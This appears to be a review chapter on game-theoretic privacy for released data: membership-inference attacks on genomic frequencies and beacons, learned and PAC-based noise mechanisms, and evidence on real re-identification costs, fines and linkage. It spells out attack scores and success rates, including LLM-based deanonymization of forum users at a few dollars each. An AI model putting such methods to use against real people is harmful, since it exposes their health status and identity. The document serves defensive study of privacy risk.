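A releaser can estimate the distance from an equilibrium without solving the game. It freezes the finished mechanism, trains a new adversary on its output, and measures how much more often the new adversary guesses correctly than the old one. At an equilibrium, the increase would be zero. The new adversary's accuracy is only a lower bound on the privacy risk, since someone else may train a better one, but this is a much harder test than using a general model as the adversary.

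## Releasing statistics without revealing who is in the data

A hospital that studies 400 patients with a rare illness might publish only the share of patients who carry each of several thousand genetic variants. The secret is whether a particular person is among the 400, because membership reveals the diagnosis. The adversary already has that person's genome, perhaps from a genealogy site, and wants to infer membership from the published shares.

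### How averages reveal their members

Suppose 20 per cent of the population carries a certain variant, but the hospital publishes a share of 21 per cent. Each carrier in the study pushes the figure up, so a carrier is slightly more likely than a non-carrier to have taken part. One variant reveals almost nothing, but an adversary can add up the evidence from thousands. The likelihood-ratio attack does this with the score

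Σ [ d(j) · ln(r(j)/x(j)) + (1 − d(j)) · ln((1 − r(j))/(1 − x(j))) ], summed over positions j in the genome.

Here d(j) is 1 if the person carries the variant at position j and 0 otherwise, x(j) is the published share of carriers, and r(j) is the share in a reference population. In the example, the variant adds −0.049 to a carrier's score and +0.013 to a non-carrier's. The adversary claims that a person is a member if the person's total score falls below a threshold.

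A common measure of such attacks is the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member as more likely to be in the study than a random outsider. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With m independent positions, n people in the study and an accurate reference population, the AUC is about Φ(√(m/(2n))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 400 people, it is about 0.64 with 100 positions, 0.79 with 500 and 0.99 with 5,000.

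Noise in the published shares shifts everyone's scores, so a threshold chosen for exact data may stop working. An adaptive attacker waits for the noisy release, computes the scores of people known to be outside the study, and uses those scores to set the threshold.

### Beacons

A genomic beacon is an online service that answers whether anyone in a collection carries a given variant. Its answers about rare variants can reveal whether a particular person is in the collection, even though a yes or no seems safer to release than the variant's frequency. If one person in 10,000 carries a variant, a beacon with 400 people would answer "yes" only 4 per cent of the time by chance. If a known carrier is a member, the answer is always "yes". A "yes" therefore raises the odds that the carrier is a member about 25-fold, and "yes" answers for two such variants raise them about 650-fold.

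*Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Beacon Services* (Venkatesaramani, Wan, Malin and Vorobeychik, 2021) applies the approach of the re-identification game to beacons by having the beacon give some false answers. A false "no" about a rare variant makes the likelihood-ratio attack almost rule out everyone who carries it, including members. The releaser has to choose which answers to flip so that the attack fails and as many answers as possible stay true.

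They model a fixed threshold and an adaptive attacker, which they say nobody had formally analysed for beacons. They distinguish queries that arrive together from those that arrive one at a time, and verified users from anonymous ones. Their algorithms guarantee privacy in some of these settings, and in one special case they come provably close to the best possible utility.

The guarantees cover only the likelihood-ratio attack, and Venkatesaramani and colleagues acknowledge that another attack might succeed. They also worry that false answers could reduce public trust in a beacon. A beacon could refuse some queries instead, but this might make it even less useful.

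### Choosing whom to accuse

Zhang, Malin, Vorobeychik and colleagues extended the game to any published statistics and to attackers that need not use a likelihood ratio. The releaser adds random noise to each statistic, and the noise may depend on who is in the data. The attacker sees the noisy statistics and decides which people to name as members.

An attacker could find every member by naming everyone, so the model penalizes each claim. It gives the attacker 1 for each member named and subtracts γ for each name, right or wrong. A correct claim earns 1 − γ and a false one loses γ, so the attacker names a person exactly when that person's posterior probability of membership exceeds γ. A marketer sending cheap leaflets might have a γ of 0.1, and a blackmailer who must avoid mistakes might have a γ of 0.9.

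The releaser has a privacy loss P, which must not fall as the attacker becomes more successful, and a utility loss U. The releaser can cap either one and minimise the other, or minimise P + κ · U, where κ is the weight given to inaccuracy.

In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of this game, the noise rule and the attack are best replies to each other, given the attacker's prior. In its basic form the game is general-sum, since P counts the members named and only the attacker incurs a penalty for each name. The releaser would have to know the attacker's γ and prior to compute this equilibrium.

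### An attacker without a gamma

To remove γ, Zhang and colleagues have the attacker state a probability q that each person is a member. The attacker's penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln q for each member and −ln(1 − q) for each outsider. As with the logarithmic loss in the leakage game, the attacker minimizes its average loss by stating its posterior, and the minimum is the conditional entropy of membership. Attackers with different values of γ apply different cut-offs to the same posterior, so the releaser can train against the posterior without knowing γ.

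The privacy loss P is now the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. The releaser minimises P + κ · U, and the attacker cannot affect U, so the game is effectively zero-sum. If both sides can use any random strategy and U is an average penalty for noise, it does not matter who moves first. Zhang and colleagues represent the two strategies as neural networks and train them alternately, like the networks in the previous section. They call the releaser's resulting rule for adding noise a Bayes-Nash generative privacy strategy.

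The releaser can compute this noise rule without γ, but the rule need not be the safest for every γ. A mechanism can leave at least as much entropy as another under every prior and still, for some γ, let an attacker gain more, contrary to a theorem stated by Zhang and colleagues. Suppose one person is equally likely to be in or out of the data. Mechanism A reports the person's status and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Mechanism B reports it correctly 70 per cent of the time and otherwise reports nothing. A leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty to B's 0.30, and it also leaves more under every other prior. Yet an attacker with a γ of 0.5 is right 90 per cent of the time against A and only 85 per cent against B.

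They also argue that their strategy minimises the worst-case privacy loss whatever γ is, but they do so by assuming that equally accurate mechanisms are always equally private. Their own comparison with differential privacy, described below, contradicts this assumption.

Conditional entropy remains a reasonable target for a releaser that knows nothing about its attackers. A releaser that mainly fears a blackmailer would do better to train against a high γ.

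### Other priors and further releases

The releaser designs its noise for the true prior, for example that each of 800 people had an even chance of being chosen. This also covers attackers with mistaken priors, who on average do no better than one with the true prior. It does not cover attackers with extra information, such as one who has heard that a certain person was treated at the hospital. Zhang and colleagues show that such information can help the attacker when the beliefs it produces average out to the true prior, as beliefs based on genuine evidence do. Their claim that the design is robust to any subjective prior therefore holds only for mistaken priors. The model also assumes that people enter the data independently, which is false when relatives join a study together.

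Processing a release cannot reveal anything more about who is in the data, provided the processing uses only the release. This result requires no other assumption. Under persuasive privacy, by contrast, publishing only a processed version of a release can break a privacy guarantee.

Repeated releases are harder. For releases with related noise, the printed theorem gives the total remaining uncertainty as the sum of the uncertainty each release leaves, plus a correction that is never negative. This cannot be right. If 800 people each have an even chance of being chosen, there are 800 bits of uncertainty before any release. Two releases that reveal nothing would each leave all 800 bits, and the formula would give a total of at least 1,600 bits.

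The correct rule adds up how much each release leaks, instead of how much remains private. The sum is an upper limit on the total leakage if the releases have independent noise, but the total can exceed it if the noise is related. For example, if a hidden coin toss decides whether a releaser flips a secret bit before publishing it, publishing the toss later reveals the bit, even though each release alone reveals nothing about it.

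Zhang and colleagues train the attacker on all the releases at once, so it can learn to exploit links between them. They tested this on five releases with Gaussian noise. A network chose the noise of the last release so that the five together would leak as much as a single release with five times the ε. At every setting, the attacker's AUC against the five releases was within 0.021 of its AUC against the single one.

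### The tests on genomes

The main tests used variants on chromosome 10 from 800 people in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection. Each run drew 400 of them at random and published the share of carriers at up to 5,000 positions. Zhang and colleagues trained three releasers with κ = 1.5, each against a different attacker, then attacked all three with a network trained on the cross-entropy loss:

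| Releaser trained against | AUC of the cross-entropy attacker |
|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio attack, fixed threshold | 0.91 |
| Likelihood-ratio attack, adaptive threshold | 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy attacker | 0.72 |

The releaser trained only against the fixed-threshold attack was badly exposed. The comparison does not show which releaser gives the most privacy for a given accuracy, though, because the three used the same κ but added different amounts of noise. A releaser trained against a weak attack has less reason to add noise. As expected, a higher penalty for inaccuracy reduced privacy for the releaser trained against the cross-entropy attacker. The AUC rose from 0.52 at κ = 0, where noise carried no penalty, to 0.81 at κ = 50.

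The cross-entropy attacker also did better than its rivals on other data. When the task was to infer which images had been submitted to a handwritten-digit classifier, the cross-entropy attacker had an AUC of 0.74 and a decision tree had 0.66. When the published shares came from only 5 of 20 people, the cross-entropy attacker identified the members perfectly, while the fixed-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.86.

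The results against the adaptive-threshold attack are unusable. The tables list AUCs between 0.14 and 0.22, far worse than guessing. An attacker could reverse a ranking with an AUC of 0.16 and get 0.84, which would beat the cross-entropy attacker in most of the tests. The text describes the adaptive attack as slightly better than the fixed one, so the AUCs are probably errors or come from incomplete curves.

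### A comparison with differential privacy

In one test, Zhang and colleagues compared their releaser with a differentially private one that added Laplace noise, with both set to the same utility loss. The cross-entropy attacker's AUC was 0.53 against their releaser and 0.92 against the differentially private one.

The differentially private release had an ε of 125,000, because one person can change each of the 5,000 shares by 1/400, or 12.5 in total, and the matched noise averaged only 0.0001 per share. An ε of 1 would require noise averaging 12.5 per share, which would destroy the data because the shares lie between 0 and 1. An ε of 125,000 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so the test shows only that a tiny amount of evenly spread noise does not protect anyone. Other researchers have faced the same problem, and the group's earlier work on genomic data used ε values from 10,000 to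 10 million.

The utility loss in this test counted only 500 of the 5,000 positions. The learned releaser could therefore scramble the other 4,500 without increasing its utility loss, while the differentially private releaser treated all positions alike. The test did not include a much simpler releaser that withholds those 4,500 positions and publishes the rest.

The learned release may also leak more than the AUC of 0.53 suggests. If the average noise of 0.0001 applies to the 500 positions that count, their published shares are almost exact. An adversary could then ignore the other positions and run the ordinary likelihood-ratio attack on these 500, for which the formula above gives an AUC of about 0.79. Real positions are not fully independent, but scaling the formula to match the AUC of 0.92 measured on all 5,000 positions still gives about 0.67.

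### Setting noise by what the adversary still doesn't know

The genomic game balances privacy against accuracy through κ. Another line of work starts from a privacy budget and looks for the least noise that meets it. In 2023 Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed PAC privacy (short for "probably approximately correct"), which limits how often an adversary can succeed at a stated task, such as guessing whether someone is in the data. The adversary knows the mechanism and the distribution from which the data came. If the mutual information between data and release is at most β, measured in nats, and the adversary's chance of success was p₀ before the release and p after it, then

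p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ β.

If someone has an even chance of being in the data, a privacy budget β of 0.5 limits an adversary to guessing correctly whether they are in it at most 95 per cent of the time, and a β of 0.0078 lowers that limit to 56 per cent. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) stresses that the same budget limits every attack, and that calculating the limit for a given attack requires only its chance of success before the release.

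Xiao and Devadas also gave an automatic way to set the noise, now called Auto-PAC. The releaser runs its program on many random data sets, measures how much the output varies in each direction, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion. If the output is a single number with variance v and the noise has variance w, the leakage is at most ½ · ln(1 + v/w). The releaser chooses w so that this bound equals β.

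Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) prove in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* that this limit is exact only when the output follows a Gaussian distribution. For example, if the output is 1 or −1 with equal odds and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the limit is 1.16 bits, although the output contains only one bit. Auto-PAC therefore tends to add more noise than necessary.

Their alternative, Residual-PAC privacy, measures how much remains hidden after the release. With the usual choice of measure, this is the conditional entropy of the data, up to a constant. They find the noise by solving a Stackelberg game. The releaser first picks a noise distribution, and the adversary then picks a decoder, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible data set given the release. The releaser minimises the average squared size of the noise while keeping the best decoder's logarithmic loss at or above a floor.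 The algorithm, SR-PAC, alternates between training the decoder and the noise distribution, with a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the decoder's loss and the floor.

The problem is convex if the releaser can choose any distribution of noise, because the decoder's loss is linear in that distribution and the minimum of linear functions is concave. This no longer holds for networks with a limited number of weights.

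### Gains that exceed the budget

Zhang and Vorobeychik added noise to the outputs of four classifiers, three for images and one for news articles, and measured how often the noisy output still gave the right class. They compared SR-PAC with Auto-PAC and with Efficient-PAC, a faster version that measures the variation in each direction separately. The table gives the accuracy at β = 0.5, and its last column gives the highest accuracy that the inequality above allows. The inequality limits accuracy because the class is one of the things an adversary could try to guess.

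| Data | SR-PAC | Auto-PAC | Efficient-PAC | Highest possible at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | 30.9% | 20.8% | 20.9% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | 45.1% | 2.3% | 5.1% | 22% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 79.1% | 28.1% | 30.6% | 52% |
| AG-News (4 topics) | 87.0% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 73% |

On CIFAR-10 the gain is plausible, and SR-PAC used less than a sixth of the noise of the other methods. On the other three data sets, SR-PAC's accuracy is higher than the budget permits, so these releases must leak more than 0.5 nats. On AG-News at the tightest budget, 0.02 nats, SR-PAC still scored 86.8 per cent, which requires a leak of at least 0.85 nats, over 40 times the budget. Auto-PAC scored 33.6 per cent there, just within the 34 per cent that the budget permits.

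The likely cause is the decoder. A trained adversary weaker than the best attack makes the release look safer than it is, so the algorithm adds too little noise. Zhang and Vorobeychik report that the measured uncertainty came within 1 per cent of its target on CIFAR-10, but they measured it with the same kind of learned decoder.

One of their theoretical results has a similar problem. According to it, the best noise leaves the predicted class unchanged for every β up to some threshold. But revealing which of four equally common topics an article belongs to leaks ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so no noise can leave the class unchanged when β is below 1.39.

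The paper also claims a consistent advantage for SR-PAC that its tables do not support. On AG-News, Auto-PAC was more accurate than SR-PAC at every budget from 4 to 9.5. On CIFAR-100, Efficient-PAC used less noise than SR-PAC at several middle budgets but was slightly less accurate.

Zhang and Vorobeychik then compared the methods with differential privacy on the averages of two small data sets, on irises and on grains of rice. They chose each ε so that it allowed the same success in guessing membership as β. A β of 0.0078 corresponds to an ε of about 0.25. The average squared noise was:

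| Data and budget | SR-PAC | Differential privacy | Auto-PAC | Efficient-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 0.0042 | 0.0865 | 0.0256 |
| Iris, β = 0.0078 | 0.0080 | 0.0753 | 0.1161 | 0.0381 |
| Rice, β = 0.5 | 0.0032 | 0.0020 | 0.1168 | 0.0112 |
| Rice, β = 0.0078 | 0.0040 | 0.0082 | 0.2136 | 0.0907 |

Differential privacy needed the least noise at the loosest budget, and SR-PAC needed the least at the tightest. Differential privacy also beat both older PAC methods on the rice data at every budget, even though it protects against the worst case.

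SR-PAC's low noise at tight budgets is doubtful here too. The targets imply that the secret started with 20.8 nats of uncertainty, as much as 30 coin tosses. On the rice data, the decoder's measured loss after the release was between 22.8 and 27.7 nats. A release cannot increase uncertainty about the secret on average, and a decoder that ignored the release and gave every person an even chance would have scored 20.8. The decoder therefore did worse than guessing, although Zhang and Vorobeychik interpret the excess loss as a sign that the mechanism was more private than necessary.

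At the tightest privacy budget on the rice data, a separate membership attack was right 57.8 per cent of the time against SR-PAC, above the permitted 56 per cent. It was also right 57.4 per cent of the time against Auto-PAC, which had added over 50 times as much noise, so the excess may be measurement error.

### What the releaser gives up

Unlike noise set by a worst-case bound, learned noise lets a releaser specify which statistics its readers need and keep those accurate. It can also protect a program too complicated for anyone to work out how much one person's data can change its output, a calculation that differential privacy usually requires. For thousands of genomic frequencies from a few hundred people, differential privacy at a meaningful ε makes the results useless, so a releaser that wants to publish them all has to accept weaker protection.

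In return, the releaser can no longer state an upper limit on the leak, because a trained attacker gives only a lower limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of their attacker's network shrinks as the network grows, but the proof needs layers at least 7K + 1 units wide for K people. For 800 people that is 5,601 units, and the hidden layers they list for the main tests had at most 3,400. The guaranteed improvement can also be very slow, depending on how many numbers it takes to summarise the attacker's posterior. If it takes as many numbers as there are people, doubling the width lowers the bound on the error by less than 0.2 per cent.

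Even an exact limit on mutual information would be weaker than differential privacy in one respect, because it restricts only the average leak. Zhang and Vorobeychik give the example of a "name-and-shame" mechanism, which usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes all the data. With 20.8 nats of uncertainty and a limit of 0.02 nats, it could publish everything about once in 1,000 releases. Differential privacy would rule out this mechanism unless its failure probability δ were at least as large as the chance of publishing.

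Zhang and Vorobeychik offer a more modest method that recovers some of the certainty. It keeps Auto-PAC's Gaussian noise and trains a network to tell the noisy output from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The better the network does this, the more Auto-PAC's formula must have overstated the leak, and the releaser can save the difference for later releases. If the network learns badly, the releaser saves too little but stays safe, whereas a bad decoder in SR-PAC makes the releaser add too little noise. With an allowance for sampling error, the corrected limit on the leak holds with a stated probability. The method does not reduce the noise on the current release.

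Another way is to make the secret simple enough to calculate the adversary's posterior exactly. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026), a database system, fixes a list of subsets of the records, with each record in half of them, and the secret is which subset the system uses to answer queries. The system can then store the posterior as one probability per subset, without a trained network. It updates these probabilities after each answer and sets the next answer's noise accordingly. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) shows that with such updates the budgets of successive releases add up, even when each query depends on earlier answers. Under an earlier rule that did not update the posterior, the total could grow with the square of the number of releases unless the releaser added much more noise. These limits assume that the adversary starts with no idea which subset the system chose.

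## Whether the assumptions hold outside the models

An equilibrium can guide a real release only if the people involved behave roughly like the players in the model. The models assume that adversaries weigh costs against gains, and that the releaser publishes once and knows what an attack costs and what a leak will cost. They also assume that each person's data concern only that person, and that both sides know the mechanism and start from the same prior. If one of these assumptions fails, the release may be more dangerous or safer than the model predicts.

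### Who attacks released data

Re-identification games assume that an adversary attacks a record only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The closest evidence on this assumption comes from reviews of known attacks, and most of the attackers they describe on health data were not after money. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* cites a review that found only six published attacks on health data. Researchers carried out most of them, on public data sets, to prove that re-identification was possible. Only one of the six was on data de-identified to a recognised standard, and it re-identified about one record in 7,700.

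Other reviews differ in scope. *Re-Identification Attacks*, which covers all kinds of data, narrowed 10,873 database entries to 220 papers and then to 55, and described the number of successful attacks as "worryingly rising". *Global healthcare fairness* searched the medical literature, excluding genomic data, and found few cases of anyone publicly re-identifying people from open health data. Among the newest reviews, *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* covers papers up to November 2024 and favors verified attacks. *De-Anonymization of Health Data* focuses on practical attacks because many earlier studies covered theoretical risks or fields other than healthcare.

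All these reviews depend on published reports. Researchers benefit from publishing a successful attack, but blackmailers and data brokers have good reason to keep one secret. The scarcity of reports could mean that deterrence works, that profitable attacks happen in secret, or that nobody has tried.

The rate of 1 in 7,700 is more informative. It is about a hundred times lower than the 1 in 75 that the 2015 re-identification game allows. The data sets differ, but one likely reason is that the game assumes the adversary has a complete and accurate list of the population, so it sets the chance of success at one divided by the number of matching people. Real lists have gaps and errors, so the formula overstates the risk from a stranger with a list.

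Models that assume the adversary buys a list and acts for money understate the risk from people who know the patient, who need no list and may act out of curiosity or anger. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (D'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which the UK's Office for National Statistics asked its own staff to find people in outputs from the 2021 census. Thirty staff made 81 claims, of which 40 were correct. Of the 81 claims, 59 were about family and friends.

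Journalists and the police also fall outside the rule. In 2006, journalists identified a woman from search histories that the internet company AOL had published under pseudonyms. In 2018, the FBI found a suspected serial murderer through a cousin's DNA on a genealogy website. A hospital could assume a very large gain for adversaries like these, but the required group would then be so large that the hospital could release almost nothing.

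### The price of an attack

The $4 in the 2015 case study came from a people-search website. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured what an attack costs when a large language model (LLM) does the work. To check the answers without exposing anyone, they used accounts whose owners they already knew. In one test, they removed names and links from the profiles of users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then asked a model with web access to identify each person. In others, they tested whether software could match two profiles of the same person, such as the earlier and later halves of one Reddit user's comments.

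Because the software could decline to answer, its results are measured by recall, the share of people it identified correctly, and precision, the share of its answers that were correct. The model with web access correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, a recall of 67 per cent at 90 per cent precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for work that could take a human investigator hours. In the matching tests, recall was as high as 68 per cent at 90 per cent precision, compared with near zero for the best method without a language model.

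People who wrote more were easier to find. When the software matched film fans across Reddit forums, recall at 90 per cent precision was 3 per cent for users whose two profiles shared one film and 48 per cent for those whose profiles shared ten or more. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to a LinkedIn page are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide.

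One of their claims is much less well supported. They report that the software would still find at least 9 per cent of the people who can be found, at 90 per cent precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To do that, it could give a wrong name for at most about one in a million of the accounts without a match, but they tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even if it made no errors on those, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, and then only about 1.5 per cent of the names it gave would be right.

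A price of $1 to $4 may not look like much of a fall from $4. But the $4 bought one search for a person whose age, race, sex and ZIP code the adversary already had in separate fields. The newer price covers reading unstructured text, working out who might have written it and checking the answer. If the price of attacking a medical record also falls, the deterrence rule from the 2015 game, which divides the adversary's gain by the cost of an attack, requires more people to match each record:

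| Gain from a success | Cost $4 | Cost $1 | Cost $0.40 | Cost $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| $300 | 75 | 300 | 750 | 3,000 |
| $10,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |

With the case study's $300, cutting the cost of an attack from $4 to $0.40 raises the required group size from 75 people to 750. The record of the 48-year-old woman in ZIP code 38363, which matched 96 people, would be worth attacking at any cost below about $3.13. If all 32,561 records in that study matched exactly 75 people, attacking them all at $4 each would only break even, but at $0.40 each it would cost about $13,000 and bring in about $130,000.

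The releaser can't take the data back when attacks become cheaper. If the cost of an attack halves every h years, a release whose groups are k times the size the rule requires today deters attackers for h · log₂(k) years. With groups ten times the required size and a cost that halves every year, that is about three years and four months.

D'Entremont and colleagues tested re-identification on real data. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, and the European Commission specified in July 2026 how Alphabet must anonymise them. In October and November, a team of six people looked for 98,501 named individuals in a sample covering six countries. They proposed a match for 1,972 of them. Google checked the matches against its own accounts and found that 93 were right and 1,118 were wrong. It could not determine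 whether the other 761 were correct.

The work took 283 hours, or about €105 of labour for each correct match. If all the unsettled matches were also correct, the figure would be about €12. D'Entremont and colleagues consider €105 too low to deter anyone. The labour cost only 10 cents for each person the team looked for, so although the attack succeeded for fewer than one target in 1,000, it would be profitable for anyone who valued a correct match at more than about €105.

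They nevertheless conclude that the risk is insignificant, because the success rate of 0.094 per cent is below their threshold of 0.47 per cent. That threshold depends on an assumption about how often contracts and audits would stop a recipient from attacking. A game-theoretic model would instead derive this frequency from what a recipient could gain by attacking and what it would lose if caught. When they assumed that recipients attack half the time despite the controls, the threshold fell to 0.32 per cent, still well above the measured rate.

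A real attacker would also lack Google's help in checking the matches. Of the proposed matches that Google could confirm or reject, only about one in 13 was right. That might be accurate enough for an advertiser but not for a blackmailer, so the €105 understates the cost for an adversary who has to be sure.

*Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) studies the same kind of search data and is much more critical. It reports many re-identifications that took little effort and concludes that the Commission's measures do not make the data anonymous. It shows with examples that such attacks are possible but does not measure how often they succeed, an objection that Wan and colleagues also raised against earlier re-identification studies. Alphabet, which had proposed stricter anonymisation than the Commission accepted, supplied the data for both studies and paid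 for the one by d'Entremont and colleagues.

### What a leak costs the releaser

When Wan and colleagues set the loss from a re-identified record at $300, they knew of no fine by a regulator for re-identification. Regulators have since issued fines for wrongly calling data anonymous. The largest was €7 million, which Italy's data protection authority ordered the Italian arm of the health data company IQVIA to pay (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board summarises the case in *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*. IQVIA held records of about a million patients of 800 family doctors. Each patient's record had a permanent code and details such as year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location.

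Four months earlier, the French regulator, CNIL, had fined IQVIA's French arm €5 million over two databases covering tens of millions of people (CNIL, *Health data*, 2026). IQVIA argued that these data were anonymous too. CNIL held that they were only pseudonymous, because somebody could re-identify the patients by reasonable means.

The Italian fine comes to about €7 per patient and the French fine to less than 50 cents. Both are far below $300, and the Italian figure is close to the 2015 study's average fine of $8 per record, weighted by case size.

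These fines were also for other failings, so only part of each amount is a penalty for identifiable data. In Italy, IQVIA had no proper legal basis, did not inform patients adequately and held directly identifying details of about 3,370 people. In France, it had breached the conditions of its authorisations. The French regulator considered the company's market position and finances as well as the number of people affected, so the fine does not grow in proportion to the number of records, although the model assumes it does.

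The releaser can face costs beyond the fines. The Italian authority gave IQVIA 120 days to make the processing lawful if it wanted to continue; otherwise, the doctors would have to anonymise the records themselves. The French regulator threatened a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay beyond six months, which would add €3.65 million in a year. Hennis (2026) notes in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal the Italian decision.

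A more serious problem for the models is that a fine may not require an attack. In the 2015 game, the hospital loses money only if someone attacks and succeeds, so it can avoid the loss by making attacks unprofitable. The Italian authority required no attack and, as Hennis reads the decision, the ability to re-identify patients was enough, whatever the company intended. IQVIA had commissioned two assessments that rated the risk as low, but these did not help.

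Under such a rule, the releaser's payoff is closer to v(g) − q · F whenever re-identification is possible by reasonable means, where q is the chance that a regulator investigates and F is the fine. Deterring the adversary doesn't change this amount. Sánchez and colleagues note that European law does consider the cost and time that identification would take, along with the available technology. But cheaper attacks can turn data once considered anonymous into personal data, even if nobody would profit from an attack. A hospital that relied on the No-Attack version of the 2015 game could therefore underestimate its legal risk, even if $300 is far too high as a fine per record.

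### When the releaser publishes again

The location game of 2012 treats each position as an independent draw from the user's habits. A real user who was at the clinic an hour ago is quite likely to be there still. The adversary's posterior after one report therefore determines its prior for the next:

π₂(s′) = Σ Pr(s|o) · T(s′|s), summed over every earlier place s,

where T(s′|s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ between the two reports.

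In the earlier example, a user is at home (A) 70 per cent of the time and at the clinic (B) 30 per cent, and her phone flips one report in five. Suppose she moves from home to the clinic with probability 3 per cent in an hour and back with probability 7 per cent, which keeps the overall shares at 70 and 30. After a report of "clinic", the adversary's prior probability that she is at the clinic in the next hour is 60 per cent. After a report of "home", it is 12 per cent. With both reports, the adversary's best guess about either hour is wrong 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if the hours were independent, because each report also contains information about the other hour.

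The error falls faster if she stays in one place and the phone draws new noise for each report. It is 13.6 per cent after two reports, 5.8 per cent after five and 1.4 per cent after ten. If the phone instead drew noise once and repeated the same answer, the error would stay at 20 per cent, but a change in the answer would then suggest that she had moved.

Shokri, Theodorakopoulos and Troncoso address this problem in *Privacy Games Along Location Traces*. The user still commits first and the adversary still replies with the best possible inference, but the linear program accounts for the links between past, current and future positions. The user can then decide which part of her trace to protect. Accounting for these links makes the linear program larger. If the phone uses a different table for each possible previous report, 30 places require 27,000 probabilities instead of 900, and remembering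 two previous reports requires 810,000.

Planning ahead matters because an early report can make a later requirement impossible. In the example, once the phone has reported "home", an adversary who sees nothing more is wrong about the next hour only 12 per cent of the time. If the user requires an error of at least 20 per cent, the linear program has no solution for that hour, whatever the phone sends.

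Medical records have the same problem, because the deterrence rule counts the people who match one release. Suppose a town has 100,000 inhabitants, and each of two releases about the same patient matches 1,000 of them. If the adversary can link the releases and the details in them are unrelated, only about 10 people match both, far below the 75 that the rule requires. IQVIA's permanent code already linked all of a patient's diagnoses and prescriptions, and the Italian records went back to 2001, according to Hennis.

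The Commission tried to prevent this in the search data by releasing at most three related queries under one random code. Its own tests found that software could link moderately similar queries with accuracy as low as 10 per cent in groups of 1,000, as d'Entremont and colleagues report. Sánchez and colleagues object that the data accumulate over years, giving an attacker more to combine. Composition rules like those for differential privacy limit the total leak from several releases, but the deterrence games have no equivalent. A hospital that shares new data each year therefore has to solve the game again each time, taking into account everything it has already published.

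### Other people in the data

A genome also describes its owner's relatives. Guo, Clayton and colleagues (2023), in *A game theoretic approach to balance privacy risks and familial benefits*, model this as a game among people deciding whether to upload their DNA to a website that finds relatives. The players are the potential users, and there is no adversary who makes decisions. For someone who can join (a = 1) or stay out (a = 0), when K other people have joined, the payoff is

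U = v · a + b · a · K · P − c · [a + (1 − a) · Q(K)].

Here v is the net value of the site's other services, b is the value of finding a relative, P is the chance that a random member is a relative, and c is the harm from being identified. Anyone who joins is identifiable. Someone who stays out is still identifiable with probability Q(K) through relatives who joined, for example by the police.

The gain from joining instead of staying out is therefore

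v + b · K · P − c · (1 − Q(K)).

The net benefit of joining rises with K for two reasons. A larger database contains more relatives, and someone whose cousins have already exposed them loses little by joining. Suppose, for illustration, that v is 10, c is 100, and finding relatives is worth 20 once everyone has joined. If nobody else has joined, joining yields 10 − 100 = −90 and staying out yields 0, so nobody joins. If everyone else has joined and Q is close to 1, joining yields 10 + 20 − 100 = −70 and staying out yields about −100, so everyone joins, although they would all be better off if nobody had.

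In their simulations, Guo and colleagues found three kinds of equilibrium, in which nobody joins, a small share of people join, or everyone joins. The total payoff was negative in every equilibrium except the one where nobody joined. When some members left at random, only the equilibrium where everyone joined survived. This follows from the formula, because each departure makes membership less attractive to those who remain, and the incentive that other members provide is strongest when everyone has joined.

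In another version of the model, people give some weight to how joining affects their relatives. Joining helps relatives who are already members, because they find one more relative, and harms those who stayed out, because it makes them easier to identify. The middle equilibrium disappears in this version, leaving only the outcomes in which nobody or everyone joins.

The game simplifies families considerably, since each player knows only how many others have joined, not which of them are relatives, but its main point does not depend on this. Guo and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that about 60 per cent of people of European descent were at risk of being identified through relatives, whether or not their own DNA was in a database.

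In the masking game of 2021, a person who shares nothing faces no risk. The game therefore overstates how much sharing nothing protects a person, and how much sharing adds to the risk for someone whose relatives have already exposed them. It also leaves out the harm that sharing does to the relatives.

Search data raise the same difficulty as genetic data. A query about an illness may concern the person typing, their child or a colleague. D'Entremont and colleagues point out that the Commission's anonymisation requirement covers only the people who search, and leaves the recipients responsible for protecting anyone else the queries mention. A model with one secret per user would leave out these other people.

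### Knowing the mechanism and sharing a prior

The assumption that the adversary knows the mechanism is often true, and it does little harm when it is false. The Commission published its rules for the search data, so every recipient knows them. When the payoff is the adversary's error or the information it gains, an adversary who doesn't know the mechanism can on average do no better than one who does. The guarantees of the location game, the leakage games and differential privacy all still hold when the adversary doesn't know the mechanism.

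The assumption that the releaser and adversary share a prior is more dangerous. A rival search engine has its own search logs and advertising records, which Alphabet cannot see and the team of six did not have. An adversary with such information can infer more than the location game's equilibrium predicts, as the adversary who knew which days were likely clinic days did. The learned noise for genomic statistics and the bounds of PAC privacy also assume a particular prior, so neither covers an adversary with better information.

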